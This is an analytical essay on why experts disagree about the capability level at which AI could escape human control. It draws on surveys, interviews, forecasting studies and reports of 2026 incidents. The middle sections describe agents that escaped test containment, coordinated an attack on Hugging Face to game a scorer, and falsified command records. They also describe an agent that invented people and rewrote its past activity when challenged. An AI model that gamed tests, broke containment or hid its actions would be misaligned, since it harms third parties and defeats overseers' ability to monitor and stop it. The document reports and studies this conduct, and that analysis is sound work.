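In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how to choose danger levels, not where those levels lie. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 (44%) took part. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements. The number answering fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end.

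Participants generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds, and that governments should be able to enforce them. The companies' current policies fall well short of this. Participants expected conflicts of interest and agreed that companies might understate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

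Participants also wanted several types of threshold for different purposes. Schuett and colleagues had defined a capability threshold as one that takes account of a model's safeguards, and a red line as a level of ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Other thresholds could depend on the probability and severity of harm, the amount of computation used in training, or where a company deploys the system. Participants disagreed about how useful computation thresholds are, but widely agreed that nobody should use them alone to decide that a system is too dangerous.

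Participants didn't agree on the levels themselves. They thought thresholds needed a justification but couldn't agree on what kind, and disclosure was the only action they agreed a company should take after crossing one. Schuett and colleagues admit that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea and that their questions may have implied it. Some participants raised doubts without being asked.

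### Twenty-five interviews about automated research

The strongest support for any one danger point comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The questions included how worried they were about automated AI research "compared to other AI risks", and 20 of the 25 identified it as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

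That is 80% of the people interviewed but only 11% of the 182 invited. The sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues chose seven of the 25 because they had published on the subject, found eight through conference workshops, and reached ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who dismissed the idea had little reason to spend an hour discussing it. Field alone sorted the interviews into themes, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way, and Claude classified the participants' positions for the charts. Field and colleagues say they aren't claiming a consensus among AI researchers.

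The 20 answers also don't all refer to the same level of capability. Field and colleagues asked about any system that could "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", a definition that coding assistants arguably already met. A participant could call such systems an urgent risk without believing that people lose control once AI outdoes the best researchers.

The participants also had concerns other than loss of control. In 18 interviews, they worried that automated research would make every other AI risk worse. In 17, they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which is much closer to the argument Chan and colleagues later made. Six participants feared that one company or country would get so far ahead that nobody could catch up, though somebody would still control the AI in that case.

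A few participants described more specific levels. One company researcher spoke of a "bootstrapping level", which a model reaches when it can do things like judge its own answers, so that progress no longer has to wait for people. Another named a series of milestones that ended with AI doing things it couldn't explain to people, just as nobody could explain a language model to a ten-year-old. This last milestone is about oversight, and it might come sooner or later depending on how good people become at understanding models.

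Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use. If so, outsiders might not find out that AI had reached a dangerous level until well afterwards.

### Company researchers and academics

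Most of the company researchers thought steady improvement of existing methods would lead to automated research. Academics were more likely to see major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance. Academics also made up most of the participants who weren't very worried.

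Company researchers said they regularly discussed self-improving AI with colleagues and that their managers encouraged this. But another doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Company researchers may know more, because they see new systems first and have watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics have an incentive to be critical, because their profession rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken promises about AI. The four former company researchers provide a rough test, since they have seen the work from inside but no longer depend on it for a salary. Their views on the path to automation were mixed, which suggests that inside knowledge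 doesn't lead researchers to a single view. But four people can't show much, and some may have left because they disagreed with their colleagues.

Field's earlier survey found no comparable gap between academics and industry as a whole. Both groups were close to neutral on whether people can always turn AI off, and industry respondents were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated. Most AI workers in industry aren't at the few leading companies, so the divide seems to be between those companies and everyone else. It may also be partly regional. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there generally consider an intelligence explosion far off, and that Chinese companies care more about making money from applications.

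### Why they disagreed about red lines

Field and colleagues also asked whether there should be any red lines for automated research. For some participants, they described a treaty based on the Beijing statement, under which AI could not copy or improve itself autonomously. Participants were divided, even though most considered automated research one of the most serious risks.

According to a forecasting researcher, the main difficulty is that a red line must be specific to be enforceable, but the more specific it is, the less it has to do with the danger it stands for. A score on a programming test is easy to check, but a model might pass without being able to improve itself. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody has agreed how to measure it. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up has the first weakness, and its "superhuman research-scientist agent" has the second.

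Participants also worried about enforcement and timing. One company researcher expected that verifying developers' compliance would be "a nightmare". Another thought that AI might reach almost any near-term threshold, including automated research, without major consequences, in which case a ban would have stopped useful progress for no benefit. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since a fixed rule can't be adjusted to the situation but everyone can see what it requires.

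Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, whatever they thought of red lines. They suggested requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and to disclose more about the systems they use internally. People who disagree about the danger point could still use these reports, because each could compare the same figures with their own estimate of it.

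## 2026: how experts read the summer's agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately in sealed test environments broke into Hugging Face together. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate on site for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to contact each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

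Other cases soon came to light. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that by mid-September Anthropic's models had hacked four other companies and one of Meta's had hacked another. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), reported that an agent under test had invented several people and used them to try to get malicious code into a public software project. When someone challenged the agent in public, the institute said, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

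Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models to an earlier METR study. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

### Were the agents only doing the test?

OpenAI said in July that its agents had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Ben Goertzel went further in August, telling Egan that the agents didn't know they were cheating.

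Wijk and colleagues support OpenAI and Carreira on the motive but contradict Goertzel. Each agent had to attack software through one particular weakness, and the test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be done that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the right answer to any task, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside the task, and joined in anyway.

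This was therefore knowing misbehaviour with an ordinary motive. The motive is somewhat reassuring, because an agent pursuing a test score has less reason to continue after the test than one pursuing power. But Omohundro's chess robot had an equally ordinary motive for breaking into other computers.

OpenAI's training seems to have contributed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company found it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. One researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. Developers can change what they reward, so a similar model with different training might have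 behaved much better.

Some critics object to the word "rogue". Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, defines going rogue as taking action beyond the task, which is broad enough to cover the minor failures that Stix and colleagues call deviation. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks such humanlike language makes control much harder, and Fortune (2026) points out that AI companies benefit if the public blames the agents instead of the people who built them.

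### What was present and what was missing

The Hugging Face attack had several of the features that experts had warned about:

- The agents took actions that nobody had sanctioned, and that their instructions had told them would earn a fail.
- They coordinated. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that might cost the volunteers their own task.
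- They reached real systems, including private databases at a company that had nothing to do with the test.
- They worked on hiding what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained falsified records of commands, though the ones they found were small trials meant to fool the scorer and not people.

Two features that matter for loss of control were missing:

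- The agents never became independent. They ran on computing power that OpenAI supplied, and nothing suggests that they could have paid for their own.
- People could still stop them. Most of the agents active on the message board, including the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those noticed that their passwords no longer worked, and waited.

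This wasn't loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, because people had a clear way to regain control and did so. But Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed the agents on 12 July, and they don't describe anyone deciding to end the attack. OpenAI had also wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, but new agents set up another within a day of OpenAI restarting its tests. The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigation didn't cover that.

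The coordination is the most informative part because it bears on the objection that copies are rivals if each wants reward for itself. These agents often helped one another at their own expense, though they also duplicated work, quarrelled and impersonated each other. The group achieved things that Wijk and colleagues doubt even a long-running single agent of similar ability could have done. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the board during the attack joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board, so the 90% figure describes agents that had already started breaking the rules.

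None of this required superintelligence. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on Sol itself, which OpenAI sells to the public.

### Those who see a step towards losing control

In the Noema article *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels presents Stuart Russell as believing that AI has now crossed the threshold, a stronger claim than Russell's words support. The passages Gardels quotes come from a podcast and don't mention Hugging Face. In them, Russell describes two transitions. At the "loss-of-control transition", a system is capable enough to achieve its objectives whatever people want. An earlier transition comes when the time left before that point becomes shorter than the time people need to solve the control problem. Russell says most people he talks to think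 the earlier one has passed.

Suppose uncontrollable AI is six years away and a reliable method of control is ten years away. We have then already passed the earlier transition, even if people can still switch off every existing system. If governments slowed AI enough to turn the six years into twelve, the transition would be ahead of us again. Russell's claim is about whether research on AI capabilities will outpace research on control, and a break-in by today's agents is only indirect evidence about that.

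Geoffrey Hinton told Egan that as AI gets smarter, people will see "more and more ability to escape control". He doesn't expect people to keep control simply by outthinking it. But he also said "we're still in control", and he hopes to make AI care about people while that remains true. He seems to place the danger at the point where AI can outthink the people controlling it. The summer's agents had not reached that point, though they did get past the safeguards OpenAI had in place.

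Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, cite the attack in their argument about automated research as an example of systems getting past containment. They warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers in networks that are hard to contain. The investigation also illustrates their worry about oversight. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They caught no lies but say they might not have noticed any.

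Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion. Futrelle quotes her as writing, for herself, that compared with earlier cases of cheating, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that the operation could then bring newer models under its influence.

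The 50% figure has no unit, because Cotra was comparing things like the number of agents, how much they cooperated and how ambitiously they cheated. An incident could be halfway to a takeover on those measures and still lack most of what a takeover requires. To take over, her agents would have to hide from people for months, shape the training of their successors, and wait for governments to depend on them. The technology ethicist Tristan Harris nevertheless repeated the figure on television as the view of the report's author, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’: Ex-Google ethicist warns about autonomous AI agents* (2026). Harris distinguishes controllable tools from autonomous systems that are dangerous whoever builds them. Like Aguirre, he seems more concerned about autonomy than about intelligence.

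### Those who see a failure of safeguards

Others read the same events as evidence about how companies run their tests. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, doubts that a program that excels at one task will soon be able to do everything else. He would look at which data a system can access, what it may do with that data and when it must ask a person, according to HírTv's *Ki ellenőrzi a mesterséges intelligenciát?* (2026). Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, told Brangham (2026) that the law should require companies to monitor their agents and check their test environments, with criminal liability if they don't and someone is harmed.

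The record of warnings supports them. An internal team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June didn't stop the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that it failed to act on several such signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A more careful company could have run the same model without an incident.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American that people have grouped together incidents that involved different failures. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of containment, whereas a testing error at Meta gave a model internet access before it hacked anyone. Only the OpenAI incident reveals much about a model's ability to escape. Both incidents are evidence of propensity, because each model then attacked a company without permission.

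Better safeguards would have prevented the summer's attacks, but this doesn't show that they would stop more capable agents. Misra and Marcus's explanation of what happened in July is therefore compatible with Hinton's view of later models.

### Who changed their mind

The table compares what some of these people said before and after the incidents.

| Who | Before | After | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
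| Amodei | Danger from millions of copies above Nobel level | A more capable swarm could take over the internet | He added a lower danger point, for a smaller disaster |
| Cotra | Danger from huge numbers of human-level copies doing a company's research | Agents may soon be able to hide inside a company | The expected date, more than the route |
| Bengio | Current systems fall short, and experts don't agree on the level | Capability, propensity and opportunity came together | His judgment of current systems; he still names no level |
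| Kapoor and Narayanan | No capability threshold brings sudden effects | Known security methods would have prevented the break-in | They now take risks during testing more seriously |
| Hinton | Signed warnings about both self-copying AI and superintelligence | Escape gets easier as AI gets smarter | No clear change |
| Russell | Signed the Beijing red lines | Loss of control comes when AI can achieve its aims whatever people want | No stated change |

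Only Amodei clearly named a new level of capability. Most of the others fit the attack into an account they already had, which was easy because the attack combined modest independence with remarkable coordination and poor security. Someone could point to the 1,200 agents if they worried about the number of agents, or to the missed alerts if they worried about permissions.

The statements that reached the most people did not specify a capability level at which AI would become uncontrollable. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts had more than 170 million views within a week, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade above 10%. Both claims are compatible with any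 of the capability levels usually proposed as dangerous.

### The October review of the evidence

In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, asked how good the experimental evidence was. They took 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. For each study and property, three of them independently scored three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote:

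- construct validity, or whether the test measures what it claims to;
- content validity, or whether it covers the whole of the property;
- external validity, or whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a result speculative. Otherwise, Uuk and colleagues rated the property plausible or implausible depending on what the study had found, adding "weakly" if most scores were "proceed with caution" and "highly" if most were "reasonable". They then combined the results for each property and estimated how a stricter or more generous scorer would have judged it.

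| Property | Studies | Verdict | Stricter scorer | More generous scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing the wrong goal after training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
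| Exploiting flaws in the reward | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible" overall. This is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. They write that it reflects "the immaturity of evaluation science" and doesn't mean that the risk is low. The rating also doesn't identify the point at which AI would become dangerous, because nobody has a tested model of how the eight properties combine or how much of each would be enough.

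The grade could be too high or too low. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and three of the six researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. But the studies cover only models released up to mid-2025, so the grade may understate what newer models can do. The low mark for situational awareness already looks doubtful, because the summer's agents worked out that many others were running alongside them, though they were badly wrong about the scorer.

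No study got a "reasonable" score for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever will, because a realistic test could itself do serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face was, by accident, a realistic test, but it lacked the controls of an experiment. A researcher would want to repeat it with tasks that were all possible, or with agents that had never learned to collaborate, to see which condition mattered. But Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers no longer could either.

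## Why the estimates have not converged

No survey has asked experts in two different years where the danger point lies, so nobody can measure how much their estimates have changed. Their publications suggest that views have moved closer on one subject, automated AI research. In 2023, evaluators and company policies concentrated on replication. By 2026, the three companies with the oldest safety policies all had thresholds for research automation, and several of their leaders were warning about it. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were also worried about it.

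Experts can agree on this without changing their danger points. Ruth, the hypothetical expert who fears replication, and Daniel, who fears only superintelligence, could both warn about automated research because it would bring either danger sooner.

Experts still disagree about the level, even for research automation. Company thresholds range from AI that can replace an entry-level researcher to AI that makes progress five times as fast. The interviewed researchers also watched for different signs. Coding ability came up eight times, and one professor was waiting for a model that could write 10,000 lines of correct code. Demonstrations, such as an AI training a small language model almost unaided, came up five times. Others would measure how much more work researchers get done.

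Experts have changed their views only slightly on whether AI becomes uncontrollable at some capability level. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that controlling more capable agents will depend on enough investment, but they haven't accepted that any particular level makes this impossible.

### Eight weeks of organised argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the most careful attempt to find out why people disagree, an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 in which opponents worked together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 sceptics had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The worried participants were mostly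 AI safety researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Each had to summarise the other's view, and the pair then looked for "cruxes", meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. The sceptics also read Karnofsky's essays and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

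At the start of Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree. The lack of movement is more informative, though it isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried the method. Only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, and another 41% said it was complicated.

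The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the best 33. The crux that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

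Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Yael and Blake.

| | Yael (worried) | Blake (sceptical) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100, before the answer is known | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

They expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 1.2 percentage points on average, or roughly 5%. The gap would narrow only if METR found nothing, because Yael would then worry less. If METR found the abilities, the gap would widen, because Yael would worry much more and Blake hardly any more. Most sceptics would respond more than Blake, and their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below 25%.

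### Two pictures of the future

The two sides made surprisingly similar predictions about how capable AI would become. The table gives the median answers. "Very bad outcomes" covers human extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being.

| Forecast | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields | 88% | 90% |
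| By 2100, people have built such AI but don't use it widely | 4% | 20.4% |
| A very bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| A very bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| A very bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

These answers come close to giving a danger point, although the study had no question about one. The sceptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, but they also expected people to stay in charge for centuries afterwards. They therefore seem to think that AI at this level leaves people in control, while the worried group expected it to take over within a couple of decades. This comparison needs some caution because some participants didn't regard being replaced as a bad outcome, and three of the 11 sceptics thought it would never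 happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* traces the difference partly to starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. Both observations are true, and events by 2030 are unlikely to show which is the better guide to AI.

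### Different questions about control

Experts who define loss of control more broadly tend to put the danger point at a lower capability level, but even people who share a definition can answer different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die known to have a star on at least one side and possibly on as many as four. With the same information, someone who asks how confident to be of rolling a star might reasonably answer one in six, while someone who asks whether a star could come up might answer four in six.

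Estimates of the danger point also depend on how much evidence people require. Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth applies once the company "cannot rule out" that a model could undermine human control, while a sceptic might wait until a model has demonstrated that it can. The two could agree on every test result and still name capability levels that are years of progress apart.

### Safeguards change the level

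An estimate of the danger point also depends on a guess about what precautions people will take. Six of the worried participants in the collaboration lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the response of politicians or the public to AI risk as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. None of the three said that AI was less capable than they had thought.

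This makes old estimates hard to check. If a warning leads companies to improve their safeguards, the danger point rises, and the warning may later look exaggerated. One sceptic compared the worried group's scenarios to the year 2000 computer bug, which caused little damage. People can see that as a false alarm or as a problem that programmers fixed in time. Companies can also lower the danger point by being careless, as OpenAI was before the attack on Hugging Face.

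### Which abilities count?

A model can be superhuman at mathematics and weak at other things, so experts have to decide which abilities matter for control. The sceptics thought that people would still have to do many important tasks after AI had overtaken them in 95% of cognitive fields. They also expected robots to lag, which would limit an AI's power over the physical world. If they are right, people's lead in the other 5% could keep them in control. But a system that could hack and persuade well enough might get people to do the remaining tasks for it.

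A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the unevenness of a model's abilities, which the founder called "spikiness", was worth watching. The founder thought a more even model would be more likely to start improving itself, because it wouldn't get stuck on the parts of research it was bad at. Von Wendt, by contrast, thought AI could become uncontrollable through a few very strong abilities. A model that won every mathematics prize but couldn't plan a month's work would seem far from the danger point on the founder's view, but could be close to it on von Wendt's if its strengths also included manipulating people.

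### The same incident, seen by Ruth and Daniel

Experts cannot learn to prevent a permanent loss of control by observing one, so they have to learn from near-misses. A near-miss shows both that something went wrong and that people stopped it.

The collaboration found this ambiguity even in hypothetical events. One worried participant would raise their risk estimate by 10 percentage points if METR found that models could replicate and avoid shutdown, because dangerous AI would then be closer. Another would be slightly less worried, because good tests would have revealed the problem in time. Of the 22 participants, ten thought that world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no overall effect.

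An example with invented numbers shows how little a near-miss can do to bring estimates together. Suppose there are only two theories. On the low theory, people can lose control of AI that copies itself and hacks well but is otherwise less capable than they are. On the high theory, they can lose control only of superintelligence. Ruth gives the low theory an 80% chance of being right, and Daniel gives it 10%. Then a group of AI agents breaks out of a test and attacks another company, and people stop the attack after a few days.

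1. Ruth and Daniel turn their probabilities into odds by dividing the chance that the low theory is right by the chance that it is wrong. Ruth's odds are 80/20, or 4, and Daniel's are 10/90, or about 0.11.
2. They estimate how likely such an incident was on each theory. Both say 60% on the low theory and 50% on the high one, since AI that people can control may still cheat on a test and break into a website.
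3. Dividing 60 by 50 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2. This measures how strongly the incident favours the low theory.
4. They multiply their odds by 1.2, which gives 4.8 for Ruth and about 0.13 for Daniel.
5. They turn the odds back into probabilities. Ruth is now 83% sure of the low theory, and Daniel is 12% sure.

Both reasoned correctly from the same facts, and the gap between them grew from 70 points to 71. The next table shows the effect stronger evidence would have. A ratio below 1 favours the high theory.

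| Likelihood ratio | Ruth | Daniel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 12% | 71 points |
| 3 | 92% | 25% | 67 points |
| 10 | 98% | 53% | 45 points |
| 36 | 99% | 80% | 19 points |
| 80 | 99.7% | 90% | 10 points |
| 1/35 | 10% | 0.3% | 10 points |

A single event would bring Ruth and Daniel within 10 points of each other only if it were about 80 times as likely under the low theory as under the high one, or about 35 times as likely under the high theory as under the low one. Weaker evidence could add up to the same effect. If 24 incidents were independent and each was 1.2 times as likely under the low theory as under the high one, together they would be about 80 times as likely under the low theory. Several break-ins by models that one company trained in the same way are not fully independent, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence.

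Ruth and Daniel might also disagree about the ratio. If Ruth concentrates on the escape, she might think the incident was twice as likely under the low theory as under the high one. If Daniel concentrates on how quickly people stopped it, he might think the reverse. Ruth's estimate would then rise to 89% and Daniel's would fall to 5%, so the same incident would widen the gap between them to 84 points. Something like this seems to have happened when experts interpreted the attack on Hugging Face.

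### Employers, careers and trusted colleagues

AI companies attract people who already expect rapid progress, while universities reward criticism. Colleagues in each setting reinforce one another's views. Interviewees generally said that people at their own institutions thought as they did. One company researcher thought that academics avoided self-improving AI partly because they feared losing funding.

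Superforecasters were also selected, mostly for their accuracy on questions that resolve within two years. In one large forecasting project, the average question was open for 214 days. Someone who expects little to change will often be right over such a short time. That is a real skill, but it may be a poor guide to a technology with no close precedent.

The collaboration shows how such groups can keep their views. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their own estimates.

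Relying on trusted colleagues can be sensible, because a colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group may keep its original opinion. A reader who commented on the institute's summary also pointed out that the two sides have different things to lose. People who work on AI safety may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate to 2%. This is a reason to examine the worried side's arguments closely, but it doesn't show that those arguments are wrong.

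### Are the sceptics uninformed?

A simpler explanation is that one side hasn't understood the arguments. The writer Scott Alexander suggested this after the earlier tournament, in which many participants may have been hearing the case for AI risk for the first time. Field's survey of AI researchers gives the idea some support, since most respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence.

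The collaboration was partly a test of this explanation, and the results counted against it. After weeks of reading and discussion, each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100. The test was imperfect, because the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and because people can repeat an argument without appreciating its force. But if ignorance were the main cause, 80 hours of study should have moved the median sceptic's estimate by more than 0.02 percentage points.

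The worried side could be the uninformed one. Two of its members said afterwards that the sceptics had made a good case about how long the economy takes to absorb new technology. Past accuracy doesn't settle this either, because experts and superforecasters in the earlier tournament were about equally accurate on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and both underestimated AI progress.

The evidence better supports the idea that what people have seen so far doesn't favor one theory over another. That would explain why well-informed people still disagreed widely, why resolving their best crux would close only about 5% of the gap between them, and why most experts fitted the incidents of 2026 into views they already held. Lack of knowledge probably still explains some of the disagreement among AI researchers who have never studied the subject. It explains much less of the disagreement between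 people like Hinton and Narayanan, who have thought about it for years.

*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, draws the more alarming conclusion that this much disagreement is a sign of an immature field. It uses the analogy of physicists who could grow ever larger nuclear bombs without understanding how they worked. Disagreement among those physicists would not reassure anyone living nearby.

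That correctly answers anyone who finds the lack of consensus reassuring. But the comparison assumes that more capable AI is like a bigger bomb, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject this assumption when they separate capability from power. Because the field is immature, it could be overestimating or underestimating the danger.

Views have changed most where evidence could distinguish between the possibilities. In 2023 people could reasonably doubt that AI would soon do much of the work of AI research. The companies' figures, despite their weaknesses, have since made that doubt much harder to sustain. But those figures measure what AI can do, and no one has comparable figures on whether people could stop a system that does all the work of AI research.
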